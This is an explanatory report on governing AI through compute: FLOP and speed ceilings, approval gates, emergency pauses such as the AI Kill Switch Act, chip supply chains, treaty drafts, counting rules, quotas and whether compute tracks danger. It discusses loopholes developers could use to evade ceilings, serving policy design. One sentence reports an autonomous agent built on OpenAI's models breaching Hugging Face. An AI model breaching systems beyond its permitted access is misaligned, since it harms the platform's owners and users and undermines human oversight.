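# Compute limits, escalation approvals and emergency pauses for large AI training and inference

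## Background: why computing power is a point of control

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The most capable models need a great deal of it, so researchers, lawmakers and some AI companies have proposed controlling those models through the machines that produce them. The proposed controls include compute ceilings, which limit the amount or speed of compute; escalation gates, where work must stop until a named approver finds that stated conditions are met; and emergency pauses, which halt work in response to a present or expected danger. No government is known to have a binding ceiling on AI training in force. So far, there are proposals, several bills before the US Congress, and voluntary measures by companies.

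### What the chips do

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and training is the search for good values for them. In the first and largest stage, thousands of chips process enormous quantities of text. For each passage, they calculate what the model would predict next, compare the prediction with the actual text, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each chip handles part of the work and must keep exchanging results with the others over a fast network, so developers usually put the chips together in large data centers. A training run can last weeks or months.

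Post-training adjusts the weights further. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the chips shift the weights towards whatever scored well, so the data center spends part of its time running the model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that this stage typically needs much less compute than the first. That describes practice in early 2024, and anyone writing a rule today should not assume it still holds.

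Inference is running a trained model, with its weights fixed, to answer requests. Sastry and colleagues estimated that one copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies, and they concluded that most AI compute goes to inference. Google put inference at 60% of its machine-learning energy use in 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90% of its workload. These company figures, on which the conclusion rests, are fairly old, so the exact split today is unknown.

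An operator can use the same chips to train a model one week and serve customers with it the next. Counting chips therefore shows how much work operators could do, but not what kind they are doing. A rule also has to specify which use it restricts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, restricting post-training and restricting inference as separate capacities that a government might need, because a limit on training does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists.

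### Measuring compute

Two units with nearly the same name cause a lot of confusion. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s means FLOP per second, and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. They relate as distance does to speed:

total compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilization × seconds

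Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

This example uses 10,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from the US company Nvidia. NVIDIA's datasheet lists a speed of 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the 16-bit number format common in training, with an asterisk. An earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) explains that the figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic, and that the speed is half as high without it. Ordinary training does not benefit from that shortcut, so the relevant peak speed is 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip. The example also assumes a utilization of 40%.

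- Peak speed of the cluster: 10,000 × 989 × 10¹² = 9.89 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- Speed delivered at 40%: about 3.96 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s
- Seconds in 29 days: about 2.5 million
- Total: about 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 10²⁵

The formula implies that a tenth as many chips, at the same utilization, would take about 290 days to reach the same total. A limit on total FLOP would apply equally to both runs, while a limit on FLOP/s could restrict only the faster one.

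An outside inspector can count chips and days, but utilization is harder to see. At 30% utilization, the same run would take 39 days instead of 29. The inspector can still get an upper bound by assuming 100% utilization, which here gives about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Even that bound depends on the number format, since the H100's peak speed doubles when it calculates with 8-bit numbers. A limit in FLOP therefore needs rules about how to count.

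The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for the EU's AI law let a developer estimate training compute from hardware use or calculate the number of operations from the model's architecture, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A regulator who obtains both figures can check one against the other.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

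Compute is one of three technical inputs to an AI model, along with data and algorithms, and all three need skilled people to use them. Controlling compute makes sense only if it matters to the result and is easier to control than the rest.

Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The computing speed that a given sum buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by paying for ever larger clusters, which they would hardly have done if results had not improved. Researchers have also measured "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows. These laws are much less useful for predicting when a model will gain a particular dangerous capability, so they support using compute only as a rough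 guide to what a model can do.

Computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms, mostly because chips are physical. Once someone has published a dataset or an algorithm, anybody can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption, and failed. But while one person is using a chip's time, nobody else can use it, and whoever holds the chip can shut others out by disconnecting it. Chips can also be counted and have a known speed, whereas there is no good unit for a researcher's talent. Large numbers of chips are conspicuous because of the power they use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the continuous power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts.

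Sastry and colleagues use these observations to rate inputs by how easily an authority can detect them, deny them to someone and quantify them, and by how concentrated their suppliers are. Compute is the only input rated "high" on all four criteria. I think the most important ratings for policy are those of the finished model, which are "low" for detection and quantification.

A model's weights are a file that a thief or a publisher can copy like any other. Control over compute is therefore strongest before a model exists and weakens once copies circulate.

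The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives nearly the same reasons for starting with compute as Sastry and colleagues. It cites them, so the agreement is not an independent test of their argument.

### The firms that make the chips

The supply chain for advanced AI chips is unusually narrow. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make the chip's logic, which does the arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked so that it can supply data fast enough to keep the logic busy. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply this memory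 at scale. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a single package.

The three memory makers have unequal market shares. Counterpoint Research, a market tracker, projected that SK Hynix would have 54% of the 2026 market for HBM4, the newest generation, with Samsung at 28% and Micron at 18%. Industry sources later put SK Hynix's share of Nvidia's orders at about two-thirds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026).

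Some of these bottlenecks suit a regulator better than others. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Phones and personal computers account for much of the remaining logic production. A cap on memory or packaging would fall almost entirely on AI, while a cap on logic production would also affect many other products. Someone shut out of the official supply would also struggle to find another source. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three memory makers as effectively sold out, with the shortage likely to last through 2027.

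There is some evidence that pressure at these points works. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. New US export controls then effectively closed that market, according to Epoch AI. Critics argue that export controls push China to build its own supply chain, and Sastry and colleagues note that a Chinese-made advanced chip in Huawei phones strengthened this worry. Others answer that China was working towards independence long before the controls. Either way, the market's present concentration could fade. It also gives control only over new chips, so an authority needs other means to find the chips that customers already own.

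### The control cycle

Together, the proposals describe a six-step cycle. Suppose the developer with 10,000 H100s may use at most 10²⁵ FLOP for a single training run.

1. An authority sets the limit. It may be a total, as here, or a speed, and the authority may divide the permitted compute into quotas for particular companies or states.
2. Someone meters the use. The developer can report it, the cloud company that rents out the chips can report it, or instruments on or near the chips can record it. After 20 days the meter in this example stands at about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
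3. The developer asks to exceed the limit. It has to do so well before day 29 if it does not want its chips to stand idle, and it has to bring evidence, for instance a safety case, which is a structured argument that the larger run is acceptably safe.
4. An approver decides. The answer may be yes, no, or yes on conditions, and the work may not pass the limit until it comes. A reporting threshold is much weaker, since there the developer gives notice and carries on.
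5. An emergency can stop the work at any time, including below the limit and after an approval. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict access to a system, cut its compute, or shut it down, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The company would carry out the order itself.
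6. Someone checks that the work has stopped. The same bill provides for audits, operational data and on-site inspections.

Proposals cover this cycle unevenly. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans for international agreements on AI. Seven call for on-site inspectors and five for reports on compute use, but only four require an authority's approval before training, and only four include hardware kill switches. Four set a numerical limit, while the others focus on verification and leave the number open. Some designs also merge steps. In an arrangement that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would verify that notice before granting access. The cloud company would then both do part of the metering and control access to the chips.

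Until 2026 most of this appeared only in research papers. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The pressure grew in September, when leaders of several AI companies backed a slower pace of development and a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

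In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centers until federal safeguards exist. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026) lists electricity prices, jobs and the environment among their concerns besides safety. Their bill would directly restrict the growth of compute. The Kill Switch Act applies at the fifth step of the cycle and would provide the power to stop a system in an emergency, but it sets no general ceiling on compute. In late November 2026, the Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

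## What a compute ceiling limits

The developer with 10,000 H100s reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 29 days. Its obligations then depend on the kind of rule that sets this threshold.

- Under a prohibition it stops, and nobody has the power to let it continue.
- Under a ceiling that approval can lift, it stops unless an approver has already agreed to the larger run.
- Under a reporting threshold it notifies the regulator, takes on whatever duties follow, and goes on training.
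- Under a quota the answer depends on its other runs. A company with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the year could do this run three times, or it could have spent its share by spring and be unable to start.

People call all four "thresholds", which makes existing law look stricter than it is. The 166 experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. They also thought neither companies nor governments should set them alone.

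### Why the EU and US numbers are not ceilings

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the developer's main duties are then to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The presumption does not require the developer to get permission, wait, or limit the size of its next run.

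The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold, and Ansari cites researchers who want to raise it to 10²⁶. Raising it would free some developers from the extra duties, but it would not allow larger runs, because the current law does not cap their size.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, above which developers had to report to the government. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) describes it as the first compute threshold in use. A second test applied to clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster with that peak speed would need about 29 days at 40% utilization to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, which ended the reporting requirement.

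Both rules relied on developers and cloud companies to report their own figures, and Ansari found no independent technical check on those figures in the EU, the US or the UK. The lack of a check may be tolerable for a reporting threshold, where a false figure means that a required report isn't filed, but under a ceiling a false figure would conceal a violation of the limit.

### What a rule can cap

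A cap on FLOP per training run comes closest to limiting how capable the finished model will be, which is its supporters' main concern. How well compute predicts danger is a separate question. The cap is hard for outsiders to verify because the total builds up over weeks and depends on how a run is defined.

Post-training needs its own cap because people can keep improving models that already exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there were 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of them. A government can't realistically stop people from running a downloaded model, but it may be able to stop them from improving it much, since large modifications take a lot of chips.

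A cap on cluster speed is easier to check, since an inspector only has to count chips. But it applies to all of the cluster's work, including work that nobody considers dangerous. It also can't prevent a large run, only delay it.

A limit can also apply to the total number of chips someone holds. A company with 100,000 H100s split evenly among ten separate clusters could comply with a speed cap equivalent to 10,000 H100s per cluster while breaking a cap on its total holdings. Governments could also act earlier and limit how many chips manufacturers make. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes this, along with limits built into the chips. It also considers memory speed and network bandwidth as triggers for a pause, since both affect how well a cluster can train, but concludes that they are too complicated and variable for the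 main trigger, though useful for secondary checks.

### The limits in four proposals

The four plans with numerical limits are the paper by Scher and colleagues, the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in an appendix, which the following table reproduces. Strict limits are those the appendix treats as bans, while lower limits trigger licensing or monitoring.

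| Limit | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, strict | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Post-training, strict | – | 10²³ FLOP | – | – |
| Speed, strict | – | – | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Training, lower | – | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Post-training, lower | – | – | Licence for changes that increase capability | – |
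| Speed, lower | – | 16 H100s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

Some of these entries differ from those in the original papers. The 10²⁵ in the first column is the most doubtful. In their discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as a figure cited in other regulatory proposals, and say crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny", which is much weaker than a ban. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the appendix may record what the group had in mind, but the earlier paper does not itself propose a ban at 10²⁵.

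The numbers for Scher and colleagues are right, but the label "monitoring" is too mild for the 10²² limit, because a developer above it needs written approval before starting. The limit also covers post-training, which the appendix leaves blank.

Aguirre gives limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for inference. The second limits how fast someone may run a model, not the speed of training clusters. His 10²⁵ figure is a threshold for registering runs in a US government database. The other speed figure listed for Aguirre and all the figures in the Miotti column come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

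The strict limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁷ would have let the leading companies double that, but no more. A limit of 10²⁴, 500 times smaller than those runs, would have taken developers back to a scale they had long passed.

Miotti had earlier proposed a much lower limit. In a treaty he drafted with Akash Wasil in 2023, states would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The ban covers possession and use as well as development, so it would outlaw existing models above the threshold, which Scher and colleagues would leave running. States would review the threshold every year, and an international agency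 could lift the moratorium for everybody if it had compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely. The treaty contains no procedure for exempting a single developer.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and his coauthors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a full treaty text with commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI much better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely, which Scher and his coauthors think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, while a Coalition Technical Body would maintain the technical rules and coordinate inspections.

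States would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest limit in the draft. This isn't quite a prohibition in the sense above, because the Technical Body could authorize larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or medical technology, unless a Council member vetoes the exception.

If a training run will use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state where it takes place must report it beforehand. The Technical Body gets access to all the training code and data, plus an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China, present at the facility, must then approve the run in writing. The developer may only use techniques from an approved list, and the Technical Body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behavior. Below 10²² FLOP, developers can train without asking permission.

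Models from before the agreement stay legal to run, with a cap of 10²³ FLOP on any further training run.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* likewise starts from uncertainty about how much compute a dangerous model would need. The 10²⁴ FLOP limit is a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues count as near the state of the art in August 2025. They chose this limit to leave a margin below the level where they expect danger. They justify the lower threshold by noting that models at the 10²² scale have so far appeared harmless. The head of the Technical Body could change either threshold immediately if waiting would be a security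 risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval.

The chip rules support these limits. Within 120 days, states would have to put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and register it. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and get approval before moving chips. A cluster means chips in the same place, chips linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or chips anywhere that work on a job together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover very few individuals.

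The draft does not cap chip holdings, so a company that already has 100,000 chips could keep all of them, usually in the same building, but it could no longer use them unobserved. The Council could limit annual chip production to prevent a country from building up a stockpile and then leaving the agreement.

The restrictions on research are the most far-reaching. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a limit equivalent to today's 16 H100s would have to fall to fewer than two. To prevent this, states would restrict research on much better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training outside monitored facilities, and on faster or more efficient chips and ways of making them. A division of the Technical Body would decide which of this research to ban and which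 to allow under monitoring. Funding, teaching or publishing the banned research would also be prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, would remain unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens had produced it. It remains unclear whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question. The number of people that research restrictions would need to cover is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

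No state has adopted the draft, and its authors acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

### How long a slow cluster takes

The 16-chip limit makes sense only together with the limits on training. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization deliver about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that speed:

- 10²² FLOP takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days
- 10²³ FLOP takes about six months
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes about five years

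Someone with an unregistered cluster could thus reach the approval limit within weeks, but would need years to reach the ban.

Scher and colleagues make more pessimistic assumptions, with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, and get 7.3 days and 2 years. I find two years rather short for a halt that is supposed to last for decades. A two-year training run would be odd, and the resulting model would be weaker than many existing ones, but the hardware limit alone does not rule it out.

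Several small clusters could also work together. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in the same 18 days if the slow connections between them caused no slowdown. Under the draft's definition, they would then count as one large cluster, which the operator would have to register. Detecting them would be difficult, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) addresses that problem.

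The chip limit depends heavily on the training limit. By the same arithmetic, sixteen H100s would need about 2,500 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, so a government that set its training ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP would have little reason to register clusters this small.

A speed cap also relies on delay, but at a much larger scale. Under a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 10⁸ seconds, or about three years and two months, if the cap applies to the speed the chips actually deliver. If it applies to their peak speed, it allows about 10,000 H100s, and at 40% utilization the run takes nearly eight years. At a delivered speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the same run takes 116 days.

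Three years would give a regulator time to find the run, test intermediate versions of the model and change the rules. It would also make the run unattractive, since newer methods might well overtake the model before the developer finished it. But if the developer can train the same model on two clusters, each at the cap, the run takes only about nineteen months. A speed cap therefore needs a rule about which chips to count together, just as a FLOP cap needs a rule about which computations to count together.

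### Counting rules

A compute ceiling also has to define its unit. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations, though most training now uses shorter number formats. Scher and colleagues count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations in the format used, whichever is higher. Each 8-bit operation therefore still counts in full.

The larger disagreement is about which operations count. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a computational process that optimizes a model's weights. Aguirre, in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, instead starts from a model's output and counts the computations whose results affect it. The two approaches often give different totals.

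Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, saves the weights, and then starts a second run of the same size from those weights. Both runs are legal if the ceiling applies to each run separately. If it applies to all the compute used to train the model, the second run breaks it, because the total reaches 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre would count the total, since he adds the compute used for any fine-tuning to the compute used to train the original model.

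The MIRI draft sets its limits per run, and its definitions include no rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights. Ten further runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP could therefore almost double the compute in a model that started at 10²⁴ FLOP. But each of these runs needs approval, and an inspector who noticed the pattern could refuse. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, but each takes weeks on an unregistered cluster, so the hardware rule closes much of this gap.

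Counting compute by model requires records of where the weights came from. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe one possible solution, in which a secure processor attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result and an auditor adds up the receipts back to the random numbers training started from. This hardware does not exist yet. They warn that without it, a developer could get around caps on individual chips by splitting a large run into smaller ones.

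Another gap is the compute used on discarded versions. Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. Aguirre's count leaves out versions that people rejected using their own judgment, so a developer could use 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP on ten versions, keep one, and report 2 × 10²⁶. This exemption makes sense if the concern is how much compute went into the final model, but it rewards very large searches. Scher and colleagues count such searches as part of a training run if the searches change the weights.

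Counting compute by model is awkward when a company fine-tunes someone else's model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights are public, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If a small company fine-tunes it with 10²⁰ FLOP, Aguirre's rule gives a total just above 5 × 10²⁴. That is well below his ceiling of 10²⁷, but a ceiling of 10²⁴ would make even the smallest modification illegal because the original model already exceeds it.

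MIRI's separate limit for post-training avoids this. It would allow up to a further 10²³ FLOP in one run, or 2% of the compute OpenAI used for that model, with approval required above 10²² FLOP. The small company also would not need to know the original total, which many developers do not publish.

Synthetic data, meaning training examples that another model wrote, can change the count even more. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes roughly two operations per weight, and learning from one takes roughly six. Suppose a large model with 100 billion weights, which took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, writes a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a small model with 10 billion weights.

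- Training the small model: 6 × 10²² FLOP
- Training it and writing the data: 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP
- Training it, writing the data and training the large model: about 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The highest figure is more than 150 times the lowest. *Keep the Future Human* uses the highest when the small model is distilled from the large one, meaning trained to imitate it. Otherwise a developer could transfer much of a very large model's knowledge to a small one and declare only the small one. But the rule needs a limit on which earlier models count, because public web pages contain a growing amount of AI-written text, and a developer who collects them can't know which models wrote it. The MIRI definition apparently doesn't count the compute used to write the data, because writing it changes no weights. The inspectors would at least see the data before approving a run of this size.

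Reinforcement learning raises a similar question within a single run, because part of the work is inference. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts of equal length at each task, and the developer trains it on the best four. Using the same rough compute estimates, the attempts take 128 units and the learning takes 24, so inference is about 84% of the run's compute. If the rule counts only the learning, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP permits a run that uses 6.3 × 10²⁴ in total.

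It is better to count all the compute, including the 60 rejected attempts, because they helped to identify the four good ones. MIRI's definition explicitly includes reinforcement learning and is naturally read as covering the whole process, but it would be safer to state this outright. Otherwise, a developer could produce the attempts in a different data center, declare that work as ordinary inference, and claim that only the remaining 16% of the compute was training.

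### How to divide a quota

A ceiling on each run does not limit the number of runs. A quota limits total compute over a period, so someone has to decide how to divide it. There seems to be no developed proposal for dividing training compute. Scher and colleagues apply the same limit to every run and give no shares to states or companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an authority could issue each chip a FLOP quota, which its operator would have to renew, but they offer no formula for dividing the total among developers.

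The proposal goes further on chip production. Governments would agree on national quotas and divide them among their chipmakers, much as OPEC coordinates oil output. The proposal's other model is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate need. A regulator could apply the same principle to training compute if it could judge how much training a company legitimately needs, but companies would have an incentive to exaggerate their needs.

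Compute could also be divided equally, by past use, by auction or by safety record. To see how much the choice matters, suppose an authority allows five developers a total of 10²⁷ FLOP a year, and their shares of last year's compute were 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3%.

With equal shares, each company gets 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too little to repeat the largest runs of 2025. The division would therefore set a second, lower ceiling on each run. This may appeal to people who want a slower pace. Equal shares would also encourage companies to split in two on paper to collect two shares.

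Dividing compute according to past use gives the largest developer 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the smallest 3 × 10²⁵. The leading companies would probably resist this method least, and it needs only historical records. But it rewards whoever expanded fastest before the rule, and if companies can guess the reference year, they will use as much compute as possible during it. A new company would get nothing unless the authority kept some compute in reserve.

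Auctioning the compute allowed under a ceiling avoids arguments about past use and raises public revenue. The richest company might buy most of the supply, which would concentrate control of the most powerful AI, so the authority would probably have to cap each bidder's share. Universities and safety researchers could hardly compete with companies' bids.

Allotting compute by safety record would give companies a reason to be careful, but it needs a measure of safety that they can't easily manipulate, and I don't know of one. Counting incidents would be a poor measure, since a company that looks for problems and publishes them would score worse than one that does neither.

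A compute quota could also be tradable. In a cap-and-trade system, the authority fixes the total and companies buy and sell shares of it. The closest thing to a proposal concerns hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* discusses "Plan A", a plan for regulating AI chips, whose authors suggest cap-and-trade for consumer chips if production seems likely to reach about twice its present level. For training compute, this would let developers sell shares they have little use for. One developer could then buy the entire 10²⁷ FLOP and spend it on a single model, so a tradable quota would still need a ceiling on each run.

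## Whether a compute ceiling tracks danger

People who propose compute ceilings want to prevent dangerous models, and they use FLOP as a stand-in for the danger. Written out, their argument is:

1. A model cannot gain a given dangerous capability with less than some amount of training compute, X.
2. An authority can count the compute that goes into a model.
3. X stays put, or the authority can lower its limit as fast as X falls.
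4. Therefore, a ceiling at X prevents the danger.

A compute ceiling fails if someone builds a dangerous model below it. If most models above it are harmless, the ceiling is wasteful but still works. The amount of compute at which models become dangerous is presumably different for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, and a single ceiling would have to sit below the lowest such amount.

Counting compute mostly depends on how the rules are drafted, at least for runs that developers declare. Undeclared runs are an enforcement problem. It is much less certain that a dangerous system requires a particular amount of compute, or that this amount stays the same over time.

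### Whether danger needs a large training run

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a reason to think a compute ceiling tracks danger in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. He divides AI development into two stages. Pretraining, the first and larger stage, creates a model's abilities, which are hard to predict. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out abilities already latent in the model. If he is right, a limit on pretraining also limits what any later technique can achieve.

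But techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model a great deal. OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text before post-training show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The blogger thezvi concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. The figures measure prediction, not compute, so they don't show that GPT-5.2 took as little compute as GPT-4. But they suggest that a ceiling on pretraining alone would have missed most of the improvement.

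Suppose a model finds a working attack on some piece of software in 2% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning that rewards the successful attempts might raise the rate to 50%. A ceiling on total training compute would count the reinforcement learning, but if that stage used much less compute than pretraining, the total might barely rise while the model became far more dangerous.

The attacker may not need to train the model further. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). This works when the attacker can easily check which attempt succeeded, as is often possible with software.

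Longer reasoning also uses little compute compared with training. At two operations per weight for each token, a model with 100 billion weights uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and a hundred such attempts use 2 × 10¹⁸. That total is one five-millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, and none of it counts as training compute.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can also weaken a compute ceiling. Once one developer has built a model with a given capability, others may be able to use that model to reach the same capability with a fraction of the compute. But a small model can't easily learn by imitation what no larger model can do, so distillation weakens a ceiling mainly where models above it already exist. Models above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would already have existed on the day it took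 effect.

So X depends on what people do with a model after pretraining, and it changes as they find better methods. An authority could allow for this by setting the ceiling well below the level where it expects danger, but it would have to guess how far below. Pachocki himself says it was not clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which level of pretraining.

### How quickly the requirement falls

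The MIRI draft assumes that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses about the same figure, taken from Ho and colleagues (2024). If the factor is r, a capability that needs X FLOP today will need X / rᵗ after t years.

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, the run that occupies 10,000 H100s for 29 days. It also shows how many H100s could do the reduced run in the same 29 days. The factor of 6 used in some columns is an assumption, included to show how much the results depend on the rate.

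| Years from now | FLOP needed, factor of 3 | H100s | FLOP needed, factor of 6 | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3,300 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,700 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 280 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 370 | 4.6 × 10²² | 46 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 41 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 1 |

After three years, a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would be 27 times too high if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, and 216 times too high if it falls by a factor of 6. The run would fit on 16 H100s, which even MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, after about six years at the slower rate or three and a half at the faster one. The cost falls faster than the FLOP count because, by Barnett's figures, the computing speed a dollar buys also grows about 1.3-fold a year. At the slower rate, the cost of the same capability would fall nearly sixtyfold in three years.

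A ceiling set below the level at which danger begins would hold for ln(margin) / ln(r) years, where the margin is that level divided by the ceiling and r is the factor by which the compute needed to reach danger falls each year. Suppose the danger begins at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest runs of 2025. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is 500 times lower, so it would hold for about 5.7 years if r is 3 and 3.5 years if r is 6. A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would have no margin because it is above the danger level. The strictest proposal would therefore hold for some years, but its supporters want the halt to last for decades.

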